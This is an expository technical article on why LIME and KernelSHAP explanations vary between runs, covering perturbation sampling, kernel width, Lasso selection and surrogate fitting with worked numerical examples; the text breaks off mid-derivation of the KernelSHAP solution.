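# Why explanation methods must be run several times before they are compared: variance from sampling and surrogate fitting

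## What happens in one run of a sampling-based explainer

An explainer takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs, called the instance, and gives each feature of the instance a number, called an attribution, for how much it mattered to the prediction. Many explainers treat the model as a black box and compute attributions using only the inputs they send it and the outputs it returns. The same code can therefore explain a random forest, a neural network or a commercial product whose internals only the vendor has seen. The best-known explainers of this kind are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose member of the SHAP family of methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, describes LIME and SHAP as widely deployed in finance.

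Both methods randomly choose which inputs to send to the black-box model. A run is one complete execution of the explainer, with fresh random draws. The explanation can therefore change from one run to the next, even if the model is deterministic and always gives the same applicant the same score.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a classifier trained on German credit data that rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration as the top reasons. A second run, on the same model and application, lists her savings, checking account and credit history. Going by the first list, Alice would ask for a smaller or shorter loan, but going by the second she would build up her savings instead. The two runs filled in features treated as missing with values from different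 past applicants, and some of the software's other random draws may have changed too, since the experimenters could not fully control them. Such a change is unusual. For the same type of network on the same data, the leading feature kept first place in about 96 or 97 percent of runs, but it is impossible to tell from a single run whether it is one of the exceptions.

### From instance to ranking

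*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, whose steps serve as a template for other sampling-based explainers. The user picks an instance, and LIME rewrites it as a list of components that a person can understand. These are words for a text, patches of similar pixels for an image, and ranges such as "age between 15 and 18" for a table. LIME codes each component as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the original instance becomes a row of ones.

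LIME then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the instance. For each copy, it randomly picks how many components to keep, then which ones. It converts each copy back into an input for the black-box model, such as a sentence with words missing or a picture with patches greyed out, and records the model's output.

Some copies resemble the instance and others have lost nearly all of its features, so LIME weights each one by its closeness. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the instance and σ is a chosen width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ gets 0.02.

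The weighted copies and the model's outputs form a small dataset. LIME fits a surrogate model to this dataset, a simple linear formula that approximates the black-box model near the instance. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions, and sorting them by size gives the ranking the user sees.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g, within a family G of simple models, that minimises

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) · ( f(zᵢ) − g(z′ᵢ) )² + Ω(g)

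Here f is the black-box model, zᵢ is the i-th perturbation, z′ᵢ is the same perturbation as a row of ones and zeros, and π(zᵢ) is its closeness weight. The sum is the surrogate's squared error against the model's output, with errors near the instance weighted more heavily. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a surrogate with at most K features and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Minimizing this objective exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects K features with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

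Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, describe LIME as one configuration of a surrogate explainer with three interchangeable modules, which represent the data, sample it, and generate the explanation. Many later papers replace one module and keep the others. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists samplers that concentrate on the decision boundary and others that use a language model's attention weights to narrow the search.

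All this takes time, which helps to explain why people tend to run an explainer only once. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 perturbations, but about ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image network. Ribeiro and colleagues also thought one run was enough, calling LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the closeness weights. That seems too optimistic, because the nearby perturbations are random too, and giving distant ones little weight leaves effectively fewer points to fit.

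### The Shapley value

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear surrogate to a model's outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that with one particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty, the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values. Shapley values come from 1950s game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Here, a coalition is a subset of features that keep the instance's values while the explainer treats the rest as absent. A feature's marginal contribution is how much the model's output changes when the feature joins a coalition, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all the coalitions it could join.

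Hwang and colleagues illustrate the setting with a loan applicant who has three features: a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding payment history raises the predicted chance of repayment by 20 points when no other feature is present, by 24 when only savings is present, by 12 when only loan size is present, and by 25 when both are present. The three features can be added in six orders. Payment history comes first in two of them, last in two, second after savings in one and second after loan size in one. Its Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (20 + 20 + 24 + 12 + 25 + 25) / 6, or 21 points.

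That calculation involves no randomness, but it is large. The German credit data have 16 features, so each feature can join 32,768 coalitions, and an explainer with limited computing time samples only some of them. Most models also cannot accept missing values. To make a feature "absent", the explainer replaces its value with values from background data, a set of other rows, and averages the model's outputs over them.

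The target quantity is the attribution that the explainer would return with unlimited samples under fixed settings. A single run estimates this quantity.

### Where randomness enters

The most obvious source of variance between runs is the draw of perturbations, which *OptiLIME* (2020) names as the major cause of LIME's instability. Its effect depends on the model. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber explained a sine-shaped function twice, changing only the seed (the number that starts a random-number generator), and got two completely different surrogate lines. But when Gruber explained a linear regression a hundred times, the weights hardly changed.

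Some of the random draws are easy to miss. For tabular data, LIME perturbs ranges, but the black-box model needs numbers, so LIME draws a number from within the range for every perturbation. Sokol and colleagues identified this step as a source of randomness that earlier researchers had noticed but could not locate. For images, the algorithm that divides the picture into patches may also be random.

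In standard LIME, fitting the surrogate adds no randomness of its own, because least squares on a fixed set of perturbations gives the same coefficients every time. The fit can still magnify the randomness from sampling. The Lasso selects K features, and when two candidates are almost tied, a slightly different sample can change which one is selected. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) attributes LIME's instability to this selection step as well as to the sampling. In its test on a breast-cancer model, only three features appeared in the top five in all 100 runs. Variants that use a random forest as the surrogate make further random draws during the fit itself.

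An analyst usually draws one sample of background data, often about a hundred rows, and uses it for every instance. If those rows are unrepresentative, all the explanations shift together, and averaging over more instances will not reveal the shift.

Training is also random, so two copies of a model that start from different random weights can be equally accurate but rely on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input and found that their attributions could still differ markedly. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) studied credit-card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest variables tended to keep their SHAP ranks from one model to another. Most of the instability was among the variables ranked in the middle.

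Finally, the score used to judge an explanation may involve sampling. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found SHAP the most robust of three explainers on a measure that adds random noise to the input and examines three noisy neighbours. Three other neighbours would give a somewhat different score. The score can vary even when the explainer does no sampling. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of Earth-system models, applied a gradient-based explainer to a trained network and to copies with randomised weights, to check that the explanations differed. The result depends on which random weights the copies get, so the test used five seeds.

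Sokol and colleagues note that only a fixed seed guarantees the same random sample, and therefore the same explanation, each time. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, which is useful for audits, but doesn't bring it closer to the target quantity than any other single draw.

### Explainer noise and what people confuse with it

Explainer noise is the difference between runs of an explainer on the same model and instance with the same settings. It excludes differences caused by retraining, which changes the model. The noise can be small. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 instances, and SHAP's attributions were identical to within decimal precision on two of their four datasets.

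The word "stability" causes confusion because much of the literature uses it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not when the explainer is rerun on the same input. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, call an explainer "stable" if it gives the same explanation for the same input over repeated runs, and "consistent" if, among other things, similar inputs get similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures the second property by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the input within a small neighbourhood. LIME and SHAP explanations held steady for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. This variation may be correct, because a model whose slope changes sharply at some point should get different explanations on either side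 of it. Explainer noise doesn't reflect the model's behaviour, but because each neighbouring input gets its own run, some of the apparent sensitivity to the input may be this noise.

Disagreement between explainers is a separate problem from noise within one explainer. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. LIME estimates something like a local slope and KernelSHAP an average over coalitions, so their target quantities can differ. Extra samples reduce each explainer's noise but do not remove that difference.

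An explainer can also be biased, so that its runs agree on a wrong answer. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, LIME kept selecting the features that the tree used for its splits and mostly missed the ones that mattered locally. When they cut the sampling width to a tenth in one of those regions, LIME selected the right features. At the default width, LIME had been estimating the wrong quantity for a local question, so more runs would have repeated the error.

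In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME selected much the same features every time for both people, including race and age, and the researchers considered the explanations trustworthy because of this agreement. But in their synthetic test, LIME had favoured the same few features in several regions where they were the wrong ones. Agreement between runs is good evidence that noise is low, but rather weak evidence that the explanation is right.

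An explainer can avoid random sampling, for example by fitting its surrogate to nearby training rows that a clustering algorithm selects. *OptiLIME* says that this gives stable explanations, but that the surrogate may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points.

### Five runs in numbers

Suppose five runs on one refused application give loan duration these attributions, in percentage points: 12, 8, 16, 10 and 14. The mean is 12. The runs differ from it by 0, −4, 4, −2 and 2, and the squares of those differences add up to 40. Dividing by four gives the variance, 10. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean is calculated from the same five values and so lies a little too close to them. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is about 3.2 points and describes how far a typical run is from the mean.

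The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 3.2 / √5, or about 1.4 points. It describes how precisely the five runs estimate the mean. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, makes the same distinction between the spread of the data and the precision of their average, and *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* warns against using the two interchangeably. With twenty runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.7, but the standard deviation would stay near 3.2 because each run would be as noisy as before.

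The standard deviation matters to an applicant who receives a single explanation. If credit history gets exactly 11 points in every run, loan duration ranks above it in three of the five runs and below it in the other two, so the main reason on the refusal letter depends on which random sample was drawn. An analyst who wants to know which feature matters more on average needs the standard error. A one-point lead with a standard error of 1.4 is too small to answer that question. About forty runs would reduce the standard error to half a point. Neither figure measures bias.

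Suppose that a second explainer, run once, gives loan duration 17 points where the first explainer's first run gave 12. This five-point gap may not reflect a real difference between the methods, because the first explainer's own runs ranged from 8 to 16. The difference between two independent runs of the first explainer has a variance of 20, twice that of one run, so its standard deviation is about 4.5 points. Before interpreting the five-point gap, a reader has to check whether it is larger than the gap between two runs of the same explainer.

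## LIME: drawing perturbations and fitting the surrogate

LIME computes the surrogate's coefficients from the perturbations with a formula. An analyst can use this formula to see why two runs differ and to calculate much of LIME's explainer noise instead of only observing it.

### The least-squares formula

The original version of LIME selects features with the Lasso, while the default software for text fits a weighted ridge regression, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. LIME is simplest to analyse without feature selection or a penalty.

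Write yᵢ for the black-box model's output on the i-th perturbation, wᵢ for the closeness weight, and uᵢ for the column of ones and zeros that records which features are present, with an extra 1 for the intercept. Weighted least squares gives the coefficients

b = ( Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ )⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ yᵢ

The sum in brackets is a table of how often each pair of features appears together. The other sum measures how high the output is when each feature is present. Ridge regression adds λI to the table, where λ is the penalty strength and I is the identity matrix.

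Once LIME has drawn the perturbations, nothing on the right-hand side is random, but another sample gives different sums and so different coefficients. As the number of perturbations n grows, the averages converge and b approaches a fixed vector b*, the target quantity. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved this in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* for LIME's default tabular version, without feature selection. When the black-box model is linear, b* is proportional to the model's coefficients, and a feature the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. In their earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they found the same proportionality.

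### Why a deterministic model gives noisy coefficients

Let r be the residual, the part of the model's output that the best linear surrogate b* gets wrong on a given perturbation. Substituting y = b*ᵀu + r into the formula gives

b − b* = ( Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ )⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ rᵢ

Sampling noise affects the coefficients only through the residuals r. If the black-box model is exactly linear in the on/off features, every residual is zero and every run returns b*, whichever perturbations it draws, as long as they include enough different ones to determine the coefficients. With eight features and an intercept, nine suitable perturbations are enough.

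If the model is not linear, the residuals are nonzero and each sample contains a different mix of them. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two datasets of five points each, taken from the same curve with no measurement error. The straight lines fitted to the two datasets differ because the points sit at different places along the curve. When the curve is a straight line, the two fits coincide.

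For large n, the covariance of the coefficients is approximately

Cov(b) ≈ (1/n) A⁻¹ B A⁻¹, with A = E[w uuᵀ] and B = E[w² r² uuᵀ]

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. Buja and colleagues give it for unweighted data, and multiplying every row by the square root of its weight produces the weighted version above. The diagonal entries are the variances of each coefficient across runs.

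The formula simplifies in one common case, where LIME keeps each feature with probability one half, independently of the others, and weights all perturbations equally. Each coefficient then has a standard deviation of about 2s/√n, where s is the root-mean-square residual. With 1,000 perturbations, a surrogate that typically misses the model's predicted probability by 0.1 would have coefficients with a standard deviation of about 0.006. That variation hardly matters for a coefficient of 0.2, but it could easily reverse the order of two features whose coefficients are 0.005 apart.

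"Linear" here means linear in the surrogate's input features, which for tabular data differ from the original ones. The default tabular software divides each numerical feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe. For each feature in a perturbation, it picks a range at random, draws a number from within it, and records a 1 if the range is the instance's own and a 0 otherwise. Because this encoding doesn't distinguish the other three ranges or record where in a range the number fell, the surrogate's fit leaves residuals even when the black-box model is linear in the original features.

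These residuals are usually small. One example is a model that returns its single input, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an instance in the top quarter. The average output is 0.875 inside that quarter and 0.375 outside it, so the target coefficient is 0.5. With 1,000 equally weighted perturbations, the coefficient's standard deviation between runs is about 0.009, or 2 percent of its value. This probably explains why Gruber found that the weights for a linear regression changed very slightly between runs, although the formula might suggest that they should not change at all.

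Gruber's other experiments also fit the formula. A jagged prediction surface leaves a linear surrogate with larger residuals. LIME's explanations of a random forest became more consistent as the forest's surface became smoother, over a series that ran from one tree to 91 trees with larger leaves. With boosted trees, which can follow the training data as closely as the user allows, the LIME weights became noisier for as long as extra trees kept reducing the training error, and then stopped getting noisier.

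An analyst can estimate the covariance from a single run by replacing the expectations with sample averages and r with the fitted residuals. The standard errors that regression software prints by default are less suitable. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) shows that the sandwich formula reduces to the conventional one when the true relationship is linear and the noise has constant variance, and there is no reason to expect a surrogate for a complicated model to meet those conditions. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that the sandwich standard error was between 0.58 and 1.84 times the conventional one, depending on the variable. It was within about 6 percent of the standard error obtained by refitting the regression to 100,000 resampled datasets.

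The single-run estimate does not account for any selection step. It can also be far too small when only a few perturbations have substantial weight, because the surrogate then fits those points almost exactly and the residuals are close to zero.

### Two features that swap places

A model with two on/off features shows how a ranking goes wrong. Let the black-box model be

f = z₁ + 1.05 z₂ + z₁z₂

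where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The model has only four possible outputs: 0 with neither feature, 1 with the first alone, 1.05 with the second alone, and 3.05 with both. The second feature matters slightly more. LIME draws each combination with probability one quarter, weights them equally, and fits a linear surrogate with an intercept.

A linear surrogate cannot represent the interaction term z₁z₂. With unlimited samples, the fit splits the interaction evenly between the two features, so the coefficients are 1.50 and 1.55. The residual is 0.25 when both features are present or both are absent, and −0.25 when only one is present.

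A run of 100 perturbations might include both features 25 times, neither feature 25 times, the first alone 20 times and the second alone 30 times. Such an imbalance is quite ordinary. Least squares then gives the first feature a coefficient of 1.551 and the second 1.499, which puts them in the wrong order. The surrogate predicts too high an output when either feature appears alone, and with fewer examples of the first feature alone, these errors do less to lower its coefficient. Without the interaction, the same perturbations would have given coefficients of exactly 1 and 1.05.

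The residual always has size 0.25, so each coefficient has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.25/√n, or 1/(2√n). The errors in the two coefficients are nearly uncorrelated, so their variances add. The difference between the coefficients therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2n), while the true difference is 0.05.

| Perturbations per run | Standard deviation of the difference | Runs with the wrong order | Pairs of runs that disagree |
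|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | about 24% | about 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | about 1.3% | about 2.5% |

The third column is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0.05 and the given standard deviation falls below zero. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p) if p is the chance of a wrong order.

At n = 100, two runs of LIME give the same order 64 percent of the time, so a user who sees this has learned little. In about 6 percent of cases, both runs give the wrong order.

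### More perturbations

The standard deviation falls as one over the square root of n, so halving the noise takes four times as many queries to the black-box model. In the example, ten times as many perturbations cut the standard deviation by a factor of only 3.2. The error rate fell much faster, from 24 percent to 1.3 percent, because the gap of 0.05 was less than one standard deviation before the increase and more than two after it. If the gap had been 0.005, the order would still have been wrong in about 41 percent of runs with 1,000 perturbations.

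Gruber measured how sample size affects LIME's weights on housing price and bicycle rental data by explaining ten data points ten times each. The average standard deviation of the weights fell steadily as the sample grew, for every sampling method tried. In the housing data, an extreme outlier had wider intervals than an average point, probably because few perturbations landed near it.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested sample size and seed together on text. They explained one arbitrarily chosen document per dataset with LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, then again with between 1,000 and 10,000 perturbations and two seeds. They compared the word rankings using a similarity score from 0 to 100 percent that gives most weight to the top-ranked words. The average similarity to the default explanation was 67 percent for a BERT model classifying film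 reviews, 81 percent for a simpler network on the same reviews, and 80 and 82 percent for two models on another dataset.

Burger and colleagues took these results to suggest that LIME is fairly stable on text and that 5,000 perturbations is a reasonable default for short and medium documents. That conclusion seems too favorable for the BERT model, and two seeds on one document are too few to conclude much about other documents. The design also limits how high the scores can go, because the baseline was a single random run. Even an explanation computed from unlimited perturbations would differ from it by the baseline's noise.

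*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows a photograph of a matchstick with three LIME heatmaps that differ only in the seed, and each highlights a different part of the picture. The paper also shows how easily a benchmark can miss this variation between seeds. Bansal and colleagues explained 1,735 ImageNet photographs and scored each heatmap by restoring pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence returned. Changing the number of patches moved the average score over all the photographs about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

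We can infer little from that ratio about the noise in one explanation. If the noise is independent from one photograph to the next, averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks it by a factor of about 42. Someone looking at one heatmap therefore has to consider the seed, even if a developer comparing average scores can perhaps ignore it.

### Kernel width and the effective number of perturbations

The closeness weights reduce the number of perturbations that substantially affect the fit. If a few perturbations have large weights and the rest have almost none, the fit depends mostly on those few. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is a common measure of how many perturbations effectively contribute. It equals the number of perturbations, n, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one perturbation has nearly all the weight.

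*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the image version of LIME as keeping each patch of the picture with probability one half. With the paper's distance measure, a copy with k missing patches gets a weight of exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The effective sample size for 1,000 perturbations is then roughly as follows.

| Kernel width σ | 5 patches | 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31 | below 1 |
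| 0.5 | 37 | below 1 |
| 1 | 380 | 21 |
| 2 | 926 | 736 |
| 5 | 998 | 992 |

Even these figures overstate how much useful data the narrow kernels leave for fitting the surrogate. With five patches and a width of 0.25, almost all of the 31 effective perturbations are copies of the original image with no patch removed, so they carry no information about which patch matters.

Tan and colleagues give 0.25 as LIME's default width for images. With 20 patches, a copy missing half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy missing only one gets about 10⁻⁷. The chance of drawing a copy with at most one missing patch is about 2 in 100,000, so with 1,000 perturbations per run, only about one run in fifty would include one.

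The ridge penalty makes this worse. Its default strength of 1 is negligible beside the total weight of 1,000 equally weighted perturbations but enormous beside a total weight of 10⁻²⁰. The penalty then pulls all the coefficients almost to zero, and their order depends on which copies lost the fewest patches. Even when the black-box model is exactly linear, a ridge fit varies slightly between runs because the amount of shrinkage depends on the sample, though this effect is tiny when the total weight is large.

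Tan and colleagues tested this on one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-18 classifier and ten seeds. They compared the 20 highest-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. At a width of 0.25, the average index was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Two lists of 20 with that score share about 11 patches. LIME became more stable when they gave all perturbations equal weight, and slightly more stable when they removed the penalty. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

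The extreme weights depend on how LIME measures distance. The version for text uses cosine distance, which depends on the fraction of words that remain. A copy with half its words is about 0.29 from the original, however long the document is. With a width of 0.25, the same kernel would give that copy a weight of about 0.25. An analyst should therefore calculate the effective sample size from the weights the software used, because the width alone gives little information about it.

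A wider kernel reduces the noise but changes the quantity being estimated. Gruber's explanations of a sine-shaped function became more alike with a wide kernel because the surrogate no longer described the area around the instance. In another of Gruber's examples, the kernel was so narrow that every perturbation got zero weight and the explanation failed.

GLIME, proposed by Tan and colleagues, draws perturbations near the instance, so they need no weights. Its binomial version keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and, with unlimited samples, has the same target as LIME. The paper proves upper bounds on the number of perturbations each method needs to come close to that target. The bound grows exponentially with the number of patches for LIME, but only as the fifth power for the binomial version. Both bounds grow exponentially as the kernel narrows. Because these are upper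 bounds, they do not prove that LIME needs that many perturbations.

In the experiments, GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations at a width of 0.25. This result is hard to interpret because the formula, taken literally, keeps each patch with probability 0.9999999 at that width. Nearly every run would then consist of a few hundred copies of the untouched image, and the surrogate would give every patch the same coefficient. Either the software measured distance differently, or the runs agreed because their samples were identical. The comparison at wider kernels is more convincing, and GLIME again needed fewer perturbations than LIME for similar stability.

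### The number of features

For equally weighted perturbations, the standard deviation is 2s/√n, a formula that does not include the number of features. Gruber tested whether the number of features has an effect by training a random forest on two features, explaining ten points ten times each, and repeating the process with one more feature each time. The average standard deviation showed no clear trend on either dataset.

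Extra features can still make explanations vary more between runs. If the distance counts missing features and the kernel width stays fixed, each added feature reduces the effective sample size, as the table shows. A model with more features may also contain more interactions, which enlarge the surrogate's residuals. And a longer list of features has more near-ties, so the ranking can become less stable even if every coefficient is as precise as before.

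### Lasso selection

The Lasso turns small numerical differences into different lists of features. LIME uses a version that adds features one at a time. It begins with the feature most correlated with the model's output, moves that feature's coefficient until another feature is equally correlated with the residual, and continues until it has K features. If two candidates have similar correlations in the sample, the random draw of perturbations determines which one enters first. When only one place remains on the list, the other candidate is left out of the explanation.

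Zhou and colleagues (2021) show that the order in which the Lasso adds features can change between samples, even with a linear model and no noise. Their model is x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, where the three features are independent and normally distributed. Ordinary least squares would recover 1, 0.75 and 0.7 exactly in every run. The Lasso should add the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, but with 1,000 samples it added x₃ before x₂ about 20 percent of the time. In any one sample the features are slightly correlated by chance, which is enough to change their apparent importance.

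Feature selection also reintroduces noise when the black-box model is linear. Suppose that LIME selects only x₁ and x₂. The contribution of x₃ then ends up in the residual, and the two remaining coefficients vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02. A linear black-box model therefore guarantees identical runs only if the surrogate includes every feature that the model uses.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which has 569 samples and 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 perturbations each time. Only three features made the top five in every run, and even their order changed between runs.

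In a further 20 runs on the same case, they calculated the average Jaccard index for lists of one to five features. It was 0.61 for the top feature alone, 1.0 for the top two and 0.59 for the top five. Every run therefore found the same two leading features, but their order varied, as in the two-feature example. The 0.61 is consistent with one feature coming first in 15 runs and the other in five.

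That test case was worse than most. Over 50 test cases, the average index for the top five was 0.80. Agreement was much lower on a harder problem, in which a recurrent neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, giving LIME 600 features to choose from. With 1,000 perturbations, the average index for the top five over 50 patients was 0.34, so two runs on the same patient typically shared only two or three of their five features. Agreement also depends on the model. A support vector machine trained on the breast-cancer data scored 0.18 on one case. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the leading candidate is clearly ahead and draws more perturbations if it isn't.

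Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the stability of LIME's explanations can also vary between inputs to the same model. Their simple classifier distinguished messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92 percent accuracy, and they ran LIME 100 times on each of two messages. On the first, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. On the second, it selected mostly words not obviously related to either topic. In a similar test on messages about atheism and Christianity, the selected words could differ between runs. Stable explanations for a few inputs therefore do not show that LIME will be stable on the next one.

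### Surrogates that are random themselves

Ordinary regression, ridge regression, and the Lasso with a fixed penalty or a fixed number of features add no randomness once the sample is fixed, but other surrogates may. A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample (rows drawn at random with replacement) and usually considers a random subset of features at each split. A neural network starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order. Even a single decision tree can vary if the software breaks ties between equally good splits at random.

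In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene (2026) compared ridge, decision-tree and random-forest surrogates on network traffic. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognise attacks, explained one instance from each of three classes, and varied the distribution from which LIME draws its perturbations. They ran each configuration 30 times, with 5,000 perturbations per run, and compared the top ten features.

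Under several distributions, the tree surrogate's R² (the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces) was close to 1. The ridge surrogate's R² fell as low as 0.047 for one classifier. Stability depended on the combination of surrogate, distribution and classifier. With a tree surrogate, the average Jaccard index was 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier under one distribution and 0.71 for a decision-tree classifier under another. An index of 0.71 means that two runs shared about eight of their ten features.

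Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene conclude that tree surrogates, combined with a suitable distribution, give more reliable explanations. The formula for b − b* gives some reason to expect this, since a surrogate that fits better leaves smaller residuals. But a deep enough tree can memorise the perturbations it was trained on, so an R² of 1 on them would be weak evidence for this conclusion. When the model is nonlinear, changing the distribution also changes the quantity being estimated, so the more stable configuration may be estimating something different. The 30 runs combine the randomness of sampling with that of fitting, so how much randomness a forest surrogate adds by itself cannot be determined from the results.

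### Repeating the sampling and the fitting together

The variance of an attribution between complete runs has two parts:

total variance = variance between samples + average variance between fits on the same sample

The first part is the variance, from sample to sample, of the attribution averaged over many fits. The second is the variance in attribution when the surrogate is retrained on the same sample.

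Refitting the surrogate many times on one sample measures only the variance from fitting. For ordinary or ridge regression that variance is zero, so a hundred refits would give identical explanations, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that LIME has no noise. With a forest surrogate the refits would differ a little, which looks more like a proper test but still leaves out the variance from sampling.

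Testing one fitted surrogate repeatedly misses even more of the variation between runs. An analyst might draw several fresh sets of perturbations and calculate the surrogate's R² on each. The spread of those scores shows how precisely the analyst has measured that surrogate's fit. The surrogate's coefficients stay the same throughout, so the scores don't show how the coefficients would differ in another run.

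*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) tests two sources of variation in LIME's coefficients. In one test, the researchers ran LIME on an image with 100 different sets of perturbations, and the coefficients varied because of explainer noise. In the other, they measured disagreement between models by running LIME 100 times on a single set of perturbations, taking each output at random from one of the models in an ensemble. The coefficients varied again, but this variation would have disappeared if the black-box model had been a single deterministic one.

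Suppose loan duration's attribution from a forest surrogate has a total variance of 10, as in the earlier five-run example, with 9 from sampling and 1 from fitting. Refitting on one sample would show a standard deviation of 1 point, while complete runs would show about 3.2. Averaging 20 fits on one sample would only reduce the variance to 9 + 1/20, or 9.05, because all 20 share the same sampling error. The mean of five complete runs would have a variance of 10/5, or 2.

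## KernelSHAP: estimating Shapley values from sampled coalitions

KernelSHAP's explainer noise, like LIME's, comes from model behaviour that its linear surrogate does not capture. But the Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates have an exact formula, so researchers can compute them for small problems and measure each run's error. They have also found ways to reduce the noise considerably, in some cases to zero.

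### The formula and its cost

Let D be the set of all d features. For a coalition S, let v(S) be the model's average output with background data in place of the absent features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that exclude i. The formula averages feature i's marginal contribution within each coalition size and then averages over the sizes.

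The loan applicant example has three features, so it needs eight values of v, one for each coalition. The values used here are invented, are in percentage points, and agree with the marginal contributions of payment history given earlier.

| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Payment history | 20 |
| Savings | −6 |
| Loan size | −10 |
| Payment history and savings | 18 |
| Payment history and loan size | 2 |
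| Savings and loan size | −20 |
| All three | 5 |

The formula gives 21 points for payment history, −3 for savings and −13 for loan size. They add up to 5, the difference between the model's output with all features and its output with none.

A set of d features has 2ᵈ coalitions, which is 65,536 for the 16 features of the German credit data and more than a billion for 30 features. With 100 background rows, each coalition takes 100 queries to the black-box model.

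### Shapley values as regression coefficients

KernelSHAP fits an additive surrogate, u(S) = β₀ + Σβᵢ, where the sum covers the features in S. It minimises the squared difference between u(S) and v(S), weighting each coalition by the Shapley kernel:

μ(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) )

The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both. β₀ must therefore equal v(∅), and the other coefficients must add up to Δ = v(D) − v(∅).

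Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, solve this problem by scaling the weights of the remaining coalitions into a probability distribution. Write each coalition as a column z of ones and zeros, and let A = E[zzᵀ] and b = E[z(v(z) − v(∅))]. With **1** for a column of ones, the constrained solution is

β = A⁻¹ ( b − **1** · (**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − Δ) / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**) )

The matrix A doesn't depend on the model. Its diagonal entries are all ½ and its other entries are all equal, which reduces the solution to

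βᵢ = Δ/d + H · (mᵢ − m̄)

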